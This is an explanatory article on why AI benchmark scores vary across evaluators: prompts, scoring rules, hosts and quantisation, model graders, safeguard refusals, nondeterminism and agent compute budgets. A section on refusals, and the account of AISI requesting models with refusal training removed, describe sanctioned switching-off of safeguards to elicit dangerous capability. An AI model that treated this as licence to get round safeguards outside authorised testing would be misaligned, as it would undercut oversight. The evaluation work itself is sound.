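# Measuring AI capabilities quickly and consistently across governments, laboratories and industry

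## What a capability score measures

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do, such as answer graduate-level science questions or find the fault in a piece of software. In most evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, the evaluator (whoever runs the test) gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, scores its answers, and reports the percentage that were right. The set and its scoring rule together are called a benchmark, and each question or task is an item. Developers publish the percentages in their release announcements, government institutes use them to judge whether a new model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack, and companies use them to choose between products.

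Suppose evaluators A and B test the same model on the same 200 items. A reports 71% and B reports 64%, apparently 142 and 128 correct answers. Neither has to be wrong, because a score depends on more than the model. It depends on the system under test, the items, the evaluation protocol (all the choices that go into running the test) and chance, and any one of these could account for the whole gap.

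"The same model" usually means only a model with the same name. The system under test is the particular version of the model that A or B evaluated, together with its safeguards, its settings and the way it is served to users. B may have used a hosting company that cuts long answers short, so that 14 answers stop before the conclusion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, found hosts that do this when it sent the same questions to openly available models through different companies. The developer's safeguards may instead have been on for B and off for A, so that the model declined 14 chemistry questions that looked dangerous.

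The scored items can differ even when both evaluators start from the same 200. Suppose the model answers the same 128 items correctly for A and B, but A's software crashes on 20 of the others. A leaves out those 20 and divides 128 by 180, which gives 71%. B divides by 200 and gets 64%. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI made a similar omission when infrastructure trouble led it to test its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

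A and B may use different protocols. For example, A might ask the model to reason step by step while B asks for only the answer, or B's software might reject correct answers in an unexpected format.

A language model normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so it can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. With only 200 items, a gap of seven points may be due to chance. When Epoch AI ran one model under several prompts and settings on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult science questions, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeats of a single set-up varied about as much. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a formal criterion for such cases, which the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) calls *metrological compatibility of measurement results*. Two results can refer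 to the same quantity if the difference between them is smaller than a chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of that difference. A and B published no uncertainties, so nobody can apply the criterion to them. Keller, Steed and Bergman observe in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's institute for testing AI models, that real evaluators leave them out too.

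### One test run, step by step

A run begins with the choice of test items. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to decide first why they are testing and what ability they mean to measure, because the purpose shapes every later decision. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Evaluators then look for a benchmark that fits their purpose, considering its difficulty and history. If the best models already score close to the maximum, the benchmark no longer separates them, which evaluators call saturation. A model may also have seen the items or their answers in its training data (contamination), and would then score higher than it would on new questions.

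Next the evaluator builds the prompt, the text that the model receives. Each GPQA-Diamond item has a fixed question and four fixed possible answers, but evaluators choose the wording around them. One evaluator adds an instruction to think before answering, another asks for a last line in a set format, and a general instruction may precede the whole exchange. GPQA-Diamond came with code for running it, but according to Epoch AI, practitioners no longer use that code and write their own versions inside larger systems.

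A program called a harness then sends each prompt to the model, usually over the internet to a machine run by the developer or a hosting company, and records the reply. The evaluator also chooses settings for each call. Temperature controls how readily the model chooses something other than the most likely next word, reasoning effort controls how much it works through a problem before answering, and a token budget limits how much text it may read and produce (a token is a word or a piece of one). One attempt at one item is a trial, and an evaluator may run several trials per item. To test an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, the harness also needs a scaffold, which is a program that gives the model tools and memory and calls it repeatedly. A single trial can then take hundreds of calls.

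The model replies in prose, and the harness has to extract an answer from it. For multiple-choice items, the harness typically searches the reply for a pattern such as "Answer: C" and stores the letter. A simple pattern would miss the answer in a reply that ends "so the third option must be right", although a person would recognise it.

The extracted answer goes to a grader, which decides whether it is correct. The grader can be a one-line comparison if the answer is a letter, or a suite of tests that runs the model's code if the answer is a software repair. An open-ended answer may be graded by a human expert or, far more cheaply, by a second language model with a marking scheme. When a language model does the grading, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to check a representative sample of the model's verdicts against human ones.

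Last, the evaluator averages. If there are $n$ items with $k$ trials each, and $g_{ij}$ is 1 when the grader accepts trial $j$ on item $i$ and 0 when it does not, the usual score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g_{ij}.$$

With 200 items and one trial each, 142 grades of 1 give a score of 0.71. The formula has no term for the prompt, the host, the token budget or the pattern used to extract the answer, although every grade $g_{ij}$ depends on all of them. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on testing models for particular applications, withholds the numbers from its first test runs, explaining that people tend to quote a reported figure as a statement about the model.

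### Repeatability, reproducibility, comparability and validity

Whether a score deserves trust depends on several separate questions, and metrology already has terms for most of them. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same evaluator repeats a test under the same conditions. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, lists those conditions under the term *repeatability condition of measurement*: the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the repeats close together in time.

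Language models' scores often vary even when the same evaluator repeats the same test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of tool-using agents, with one unchanged configuration of 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4%, so a single evaluator could have reported both A's figure and B's without altering anything. The paper traces the variation to the agent, which takes a different route through the tasks each time, and to the grader, a language model that writes new marking criteria on every run. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully remove the randomness, because the way a host groups requests together can still change the output. *Beyond Leaderboards* records a grader that, at temperature zero, changed its verdict on 16.2% of the items it saw again.

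Reproducibility is how closely results agree when a different evaluator, with its own set-up, measures the same thing. In JCGM's vocabulary, the locations, operators and measuring systems all differ, and the measuring systems may even follow different procedures. Comparability is whether a difference between two systems' scores can be read as a difference between the systems. JCGM's definition of *metrological comparability of measurement results* requires a common reference. Its example is the distances from the Earth to the Moon and from Paris to London, which are comparable because both trace back to the metre. AI evaluation has no equivalent of the metre, so two scores share a reference only as far as the items, the marking and the conditions were alike.

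Validity is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Keller and colleagues give the example of a model that answers mathematics problems accurately. The benchmark records only that accuracy, but people then claim that the model can reason mathematically. A related concern is whether a result holds outside the test.

These properties can fail separately, as four more invented cases show.

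- **Repeatability fails.** A moody grader makes single runs scatter by ten points. Two evaluators who each average fifty runs nevertheless arrive at the same figure, both treat all models alike, and the tasks are well chosen.
- **Reproducibility fails.** A gets 71% every time and B gets 64% every time, because B allows the model less room to reason. Each ranks ten models soundly within its own table, and each set of conditions is a fair test of the ability in question.
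- **Comparability fails.** A developer prints its new model's score at maximum reasoning effort beside a rival's at the default setting. Anyone who follows the stated settings will get both numbers again, and the items are good ones, but the gap mixes the models with the settings.
- **Validity fails.** In a multiple-choice benchmark the longest option is nearly always correct. Every evaluator gets the same high score, run after run, and a model that scores higher really is better than its rival, though at spotting long options.

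Repeatability and reproducibility are harder to separate in practice than in theory. In the case of the moody grader, the two evaluators agree only because they can do fifty runs each. With one run each, poor repeatability would look like poor reproducibility, and an outsider who saw only the two scores could not tell which was the problem.

Machine-learning papers often use "reproducibility" in a narrower sense. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers and found that authors used repeatability, reproducibility and replicability interchangeably. It adopts the Association for Computing Machinery's scheme, in which a result is reproducible if another team obtains it with the original code and data, and replicable if the other team uses different code or data. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and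 Machine Learning Research?* (2024) calls both reproducibility, but distinguishes dependent reproducibility, which reuses the original code and data, from independent reproducibility, which starts from a new implementation.

Rerunning the code catches misreported numbers and missing files, but it is weak evidence about a capability. If B had simply run A's program, B would also have dropped the items that crashed and confirmed 71%, and neither would have noticed. Raff and colleagues likewise point out that, in research generally, an exact reproduction can be meaningless if the original experiment contained a mistake. The metrologists' sense is therefore more useful for capability scores. The choice matters in practice because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, and an evaluator could satisfy the narrow reading with very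 little work.

### Who evaluates, and what they decide

Developers test their own models throughout training and again before release to decide whether a model is ready and whether its safeguards are sufficient for the way they plan to offer it. They know better than anyone which prompts and settings suit the model. They also have a commercial interest in high scores, which is one reason outsiders repeat the tests.

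National institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, test models on behalf of governments. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute published before taking its present name in February 2025, sets out what it wants from a test. The institute advises government on what a model could help people do, including people who mean harm, and gives developers findings they can use to strengthen their safeguards. This requires more access than an ordinary customer has, so the institute asks for a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and permission to train the model further. It then adjusts prompts, tools and settings, a process called elicitation, until the test shows the level of ability it is meant to measure. That level is not always the maximum. When the concern is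 what a novice could do with a chatbot, the institute wants prompts that a novice would write, possibly taken from recordings of real novices. The institute thought the science was too new for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

Independent evaluators such as Epoch AI mostly leave the decision to their readers, who want to know which model is ahead and how fast the field is moving. For that purpose, Epoch AI recommends one standard scaffold for every model, since tailoring the set-up to each would make direct comparison difficult. To find out what the best systems can do, it recommends running them inside leading commercial products instead, though this makes the results somewhat less reproducible. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science takes a slightly different position. It holds that marking should always be the same for all models,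 but that prompts and settings may vary when the aim is to find out what a model is capable of, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Both positions seem right for their purposes, but problems arise when a score from one kind of test appears in a table of scores from the other.

Buyers have the narrowest question, which is whether a product will do their work. They leave its safeguards on and care more about its ordinary results than its best ones. US federal agencies can try out models on USAi, a platform of the General Services Administration (GSA), before they buy. They can also rerun the evaluations later to see whether a model has got worse at a given use, according to FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*. GSA's chief data scientist told FedScoop that general advice on how often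 to do so would be a platitude until his office understood an agency's exact use case. CAISI, which is part of NIST, is helping GSA develop methods for measuring performance, security and function in what NIST calls real-world user workflows. A draft framework that NIST released in August 2026 gives organisations a structured way to build their own evaluations in place of one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

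Suppose A is a national institute and B is a government department. A switched off the model's safeguards, tried a dozen prompts on practice items and allowed a generous token budget. B used the product as delivered, with the sort of prompt its staff would type. A's score of 71% estimates what a determined user could get out of the model, while B's 64% estimates what the department's employees will get. If B used A's score to predict its own results, it would expect about 14 more correct answers in every 200 than its staff would get.

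## Prompts, answer scoring and access to the model

A dispute from 2023 shows how far scores can diverge even on a multiple-choice test, which should be the easiest kind to reproduce because everyone starts from the same questions, options and answer key. The models involved are long out of date, but few later cases have such complete figures.

### The 2023 dispute over LLaMA's MMLU score

The company Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. One of its tests was MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Users noticed that LLaMA, a language model from Meta, scored far lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation software. The leaderboard used a program from EleutherAI, a non-profit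 laboratory, while Meta had adapted the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. Hugging Face added a third program, Stanford's HELM, and ran all three on the same models.

The prompts differed only slightly. The original code opened with a line naming the subject, then gave the question and the lettered options. HELM added "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's harness also added it, but left out the subject line and put "Choices:" above the options. All three programs first showed the model five solved examples.

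The programs differed more in what they counted as the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and each program used those probabilities differently.

- **The original code** compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most probable letter as the answer. It ignored any other word that the model might have preferred.
- **HELM** let the model write its most probable next token and checked whether that was the correct letter. If the model favoured the right letter among the four but some unrelated word above all of them, it earned the point under the original code and lost it under HELM.
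- **EleutherAI's harness** calculated the probability of each complete answer, the letter together with the text after it, and took the most probable one.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

EleutherAI's harness scored LLaMA-65B about 15 points lower than the other two programs did and GPT-NeoX-20B seven points higher, so no fixed correction could convert its scores into theirs. Falcon-40B ranked third under the other two programs and first under EleutherAI's. EleutherAI's community later rewrote the harness's MMLU test to match the original code.

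Hugging Face varied the prompt and the scoring rule together. Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, held the prompt constant and varied only the rule. They ran three sizes of Llama 2 and one other open model, Mistral-7B, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. One of their four rules compared letters. The other three compared complete answers, starting from the logarithm of an answer's probability. For an answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$ this is

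$$\ell=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(t_j\mid \text{prompt},t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}).$$

No term can be above zero, so each extra token tends to lower the total, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Two of the rules correct for this by dividing $\ell$ by the answer's length, in tokens or in characters. For example, if each token has probability 0.2 in a three-token option and 0.4 in a six-token option, the short option has the higher total (−4.8 against −5.5), but the long option has the higher score per token (−0.9 against −1.6).

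The same model's score on the same benchmark varied by 5 to 26 points depending on the scoring rule. The largest gap was on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, where Llama2-70B scored 25.1% when the rule compared letters and 50.8% when it compared complete answers without a length correction. All four models scored between 22.9% and 25.1% under the letter rule, about the same as guessing. The prompts in this study included no solved examples, which show a model that it should reply with a letter, so the letter rule probably looked worse than it usually would.

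Correcting for length did not always help. Dividing by the number of characters raised Llama2-70B's score from 64.8% to 83.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but lowered it from 50.8% to 47.0% on MedQA. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Mistral-7B beat Llama2-70B by 64.6% to 61.2% under the letter rule, although the paper describes Llama2-70B as the best model throughout. Llama2-70B scored higher under the other three rules.

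### Set-up and access in current tests

Evaluators can't see the token probabilities of many commercial models, so they now usually let the model write an answer and extract the choice from its text. Epoch AI divides the remaining decisions into two groups. Benchmark set-up includes the prompt, settings and scoring, and model access covers everything between the evaluator's program and the model.

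Epoch AI found that four popular evaluation libraries used four different prompts for GPQA-Diamond, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. These choices had little effect, since chance could explain the six-point spread in Epoch AI's own runs, and developers' published scores matched those of independent evaluators. Epoch AI thinks prompt wording mattered more for older models and still matters for agents, where the scaffold has the largest effect of any set-up choice.

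The way a model was accessed made more difference to scores. Programs reach a model through an API, a defined format for requests and replies, and one model may be available through several. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its own newer API instead of the format that most companies support. MiniMax, another developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated user. Both companies have an interest in promoting their own interfaces, and Epoch AI did not test their figures.

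Epoch AI tested hosting companies by running several open models on GPQA-Diamond four times through each company. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% at some hosts and below 40% at others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which describes Epoch AI's chart. Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived at once, and others sent back empty replies. In one case the setting for reasoning effort never reached the model, so all three effort levels gave the same score.

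Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked it as a wrong answer if it still failed, which widened the gaps. For its public rankings, it normally clears all such errors before reporting a score. The 40-point difference therefore shows what could happen if an evaluator never looked at the error messages, and careful evaluators should disagree by much less. Hosts also served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models. They generally fix such faults over time, so evaluators are more likely to encounter them soon after a model's release.

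### Language models as graders

When a second language model marks open-ended answers, evaluators validate it by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead. Two graders who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Most studies therefore use Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

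People also disagree with each other, so researchers usually check whether the model agrees with people about as well as people agree among themselves. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and three models checked responses to 101 tasks against lists of criteria. The experts agreed with each other at κ = 0.589. The models' average agreement with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Two of the models therefore did as well as an expert, though the experts often disagreed.

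That standard means little when people agree with each other only slightly more often than chance. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts and a model chose the better of two research reports. The model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, and chance would give 50%. The study covered only ten pairs of reports.

The largest of these comparisons, *Judge's Verdict* (2025), tested 54 model graders on 1,994 items that three people had each marked. The people agreed with each other at κ = 0.801. Marks from 36 graders correlated strongly with the human marks, but only 27 of those graders also reached human-like agreement. Correlation is the weaker test, because a grader that gives every answer one mark too many still correlates perfectly with people.

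Models can mark answers too generously. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked other models' answers to a Polish legal examination and gave uniformly higher scores than the human committee did. Its marks for style were similar to the committee's, but it largely missed the weaknesses in legal reasoning that the committee had found.

Agreement also varies with the kind of judgement. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), model graders gave the same verdict as five experts on 92% of answers when judging validity, but on only 66.7% when rating structure on a five-level scale, though nearly all of the structure ratings were within one level. Verbal labels for kappa also need some caution. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of appeal judgments, describes κ = 0.452 as substantial agreement, a term the usual scale reserves for values above 0.6.

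The seven-point gap between evaluators A and B can occur even when their graders have a high kappa. Suppose the model answers 140 of the 200 items correctly. A's grader accepts all 140 and also two wrong answers, while B's grader accepts no wrong answers but rejects 12 correct ones. A reports 71% and B reports 64%. The graders agree on 186 items, which gives κ = 0.84, higher than the agreement between people in *Judge's Verdict*. The gap is large because A's grader accepts the answer and B's rejects it in all 14 disagreements. An evaluator therefore needs to check whether a grader tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, as well as how often it errs.

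The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using several graders and a statistical correction called prediction-powered inference. In the simplest form of this correction, the evaluator takes the grader's average mark over all items and adds the average difference between human and machine marks on a sample marked by people. If people marked 50 of B's items and found three correct answers that the grader had rejected, B would add 6 points and report 70%. With such a small sample, the correction would be uncertain by several points.

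### One model name, several systems

Evaluators who use the same prompt and grader may still be testing different systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. According to InfoQ (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, and a faulty server configuration corrupted some output. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand. The bugs affected different platforms at different rates, so two evaluators who tested Claude in the same week could have got different scores. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and another postmortem from the company.

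Hosts of open models can change much more without changing the model's name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that hosts may retrain the model, add safety layers, rewrite prompts, change default settings or send requests to a related variant.

Hosts may also save memory by quantising a model, which means reducing the numerical precision of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers commonly release weights in a 16-bit format, and hosts can compress them to 8 or 4 bits. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that 8-bit versions of Apertus, an open model, lost almost nothing, but that using a 4-bit format in one part of the smaller model produced invalid numbers instead of scores for the next token.

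The number of bits is a poor guide to how precision affects a model's scores. *HindsightBench* (2026), which tests whether models use knowledge of later events in decisions set in the past, ran one model at three precisions. The 4-bit version gave results consistent with the 8-bit reference, but the 16-bit version failed the study's stability check on one measure. The paper recommends reporting the precision and checking stability before comparing scores across precisions.

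Evaluators often can't find out the numerical precision of the model they are testing. The French government runs a site where people compare answers from different models, and *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the project, acknowledges that some of the site's model hosts may serve versions at 8 bits or lower without disclosing it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three statistical methods of detecting this from a model's replies. For two of the three small models tested, none of the methods could reliably detect the 8-bit version.

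A change that statistical tests can't detect may be harmless for short answers, but its effects can build up over long ones. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, checks other companies' hosting of them with competition mathematics problems that need long answers. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, this exposes quantisation damage and memory faults that short benchmarks miss.

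Hosts' limits on output length can also lower a model's score. Epoch AI reports that gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, and that several hosts allow fewer. Epoch AI excluded those hosts, but an evaluator who kept them would have marked unfinished answers as wrong.

A conversation can reach the model in the wrong format. A chat model receives the whole exchange as one long text, in which a piece of code called a chat template inserts special markers between the instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies. If the template is faulty or outdated, the format differs from the one the model learned in training, and its answers may get worse without any error message. General instructions placed before the conversation also matter. The French site at first ran open models without such instructions, while commercial models usually came with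 their developers' defaults. One open model needed a custom instruction to perform comparably.

These faults can also occur when evaluators run the model themselves. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's experience of running Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models. Tool calling was "broken" on the first attempt, although the model had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error in a test of 4,000 requests on Moonshot AI's own service.

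The International Network advises evaluators to run a few items first and investigate if the results differ substantially from published scores. This should catch most serious faults, but an evaluator who looks for bugs only when a score is lower than the developer's will miss errors that raise scores.

### Refusals and disabled safeguards

Safeguards can lower a score even when the software works correctly, because a typical grader records a refusal as a failure. If a model would answer a share $p$ of the items correctly but refuses a share $r$, and the refused items are no harder than the rest, its score falls to $(1-r)p$. Refusing one item in ten would lower a score of 71% to 64%. The effect could be much larger in chemistry or computer security, because safeguards are built to block questions that test dangerous knowledge.

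A refusal may come from the model's training, from a filter the developer runs alongside the model, or from a layer a hosting company has added. Switching off the developer's filter leaves the other two in place. Two evaluators who truthfully report "safeguards off" may therefore have tested with different safeguards still active.

The International Network wants evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and why, along with any attempts to bypass them and the results. It also recommends searching the replies for typical refusal phrases and reading a selection, because refusals can be subtle. It acknowledges that no robust method prevents unintended refusals. Reporting refusals separately from wrong answers would keep a government institute from mistaking a refusal for inability, and a buyer could still count refusals as failures.

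### Why temperature zero does not remove variation

Even at temperature zero, when a model always picks its most probable next token, the same prompt can produce different replies because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. A model performs an enormous number of additions for each token, and doing them in a different order shifts the final probabilities a little.

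The shift usually doesn't change the reply, but it can when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one reply in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and another reply to the same question in which "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. One different word can change the rest of the reply, and a long chain of reasoning has many points where this can happen.

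Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the many parts of a graphics processor that work in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls this incomplete, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gave identical results. It argues that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the reply to one user depends on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses the same explanation.

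The laboratory sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace, and eight with "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues measured how scores vary with processor type, number of processors and batch size by running four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of the three. In a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's scores on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's scores had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

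*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of variation is similar in size across models, and concluded that it is unlikely to explain why one model outscores another. That seems right for large benchmarks, but with only 30 problems, a single run of each model could still rank two models in the wrong order.

Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size can prevent this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab used it, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the software. Serving programs have begun to include the method, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). An evaluator who reaches a model through a company's API can't install the software, so they have to measure the variation by repeating the test.

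## Agent tools, computing budgets and the search for best performance

Results vary more in agent tests than in question-and-answer tests. An agent acts on what it has just written, so one changed word can lead to a different command, result and next step. This is partly why results varied so widely across repeated runs of LiveMCPBench. Evaluators also have more to decide, because an agent needs a scaffold, tools, a way to keep track of its earlier work and a rule for when to stop.

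### Scaffolds, tools and limits

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses its next action. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests agents, also uses its own scaffold, Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Companies also build scaffolds into coding products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and tune them to their own models.

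METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no clear advantage for those products over a general-purpose loop. METR compared time horizons, where a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. With Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results. With OpenAI's GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR looked for technical faults where the commercial scaffolds had done much worse, and rescored some correct answers that its own code had marked wrong because of stray spaces or line breaks. These checks could only raise the scores of Claude Code and Codex, although METR thinks better prompting might still improve both products moderately.

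This is compatible with Epoch AI's view that the scaffold matters most for agents, since METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well. Even good scaffolds may suit some models better than others. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so a test that used only ReAct would have favoured Opus 4.5.

A model with a Python interpreter can run a calculation that it would otherwise have to work through in text. Long tasks overflow the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. The scaffold can then end the attempt, drop the oldest steps, or replace them with a summary that the model writes, a method called compaction. A poor summary may leave out details the agent still needs, such as a password it found 200 steps earlier.

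Evaluators limit each attempt by tokens, turns (calls to the model), hours or money, and there is no fixed conversion between these limits. Under a time limit, a model on a slow server can take fewer steps. A total token budget counts the text the model reads and writes, and an agent typically rereads its history at every call. With 100,000 tokens of history, 100 calls use 10 million tokens.

### What larger budgets revealed

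*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests how much these limits matter. Inference compute is the computing a model uses while working on an item, as opposed to during training. The team ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks with a single ReAct-style scaffold. The paper also reuses AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

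The team made three changes to the usual protocol. It raised the token budget to between 5 and 30 million per trial, and up to 100 million for the cybersecurity tests. It compacted the running text whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. It also let the model submit up to 999 answers per trial, stopping early if a second model judged that the answers had become repetitive. After each submission in the main experiment, the model was told whether its answer was correct in half the trials, and only that it had been saved in the other half. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

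The team compared scores at the full budget with scores at the budget that published tests typically allow. The gains below are averages over the six models and both kinds of trial.

| Benchmark | Typical token budget | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
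| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The published limits for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench count only output, so the true starting points are somewhat higher than the table shows, and the gains may be somewhat smaller.

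The small gains in software engineering partly reflect the token budgets they are measured from. TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task, from ten minutes to 3.3 hours, and the team estimated how many tokens its own runs had used by that limit. The table starts from the estimate for the longest limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises to 10 million. The two documents could therefore give readers opposite impressions of how much compute matters for software.

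HealthBench seems to be a real exception. Every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget, perhaps because the test gives models no way to check their advice. AISI suspects that compute helps most where an agent can run its code or test its attack.

Many models were still improving when they ran out of tokens, including all six on TerminalBench and all ten on AISI's suite of 71 short hacking challenges. However, the test for "still improving" was lenient, requiring only that a model's score rise over the last doubling of the budget at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On TerminalBench, about three extra successes in a model's 860 trials would have been enough.

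Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks in the main experiment, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 points without this feedback. McFadyen and colleagues scored each trial by its best submission, even when the model could not have known which one that was. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was greatest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

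The team also calculated what would happen if ten short trials split the tokens of one long trial, and a task counted as solved when any of the ten succeeded. The average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short trials than with one long one.

### Newer models gain more, and ranks can change

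At the largest budgets, newer models generally scored higher, with HealthBench again the exception. Most of the improvement came from solving more tasks and solving them more consistently, while using fewer tokens contributed less. On the hacking challenges, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. Evidence for this was weak or absent on the other three benchmarks in that analysis, so small budgets may not always understate newer models' abilities more than older models'.

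The case for testing with large budgets is strongest in cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, each ran part of their private test collections with unusually large budgets, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that extra budget had rarely changed results until recently, because models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Models from November 2025 onwards could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

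AISI acknowledges that it ran too few trials to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the models, although older models gained less in the same type of scaffold.

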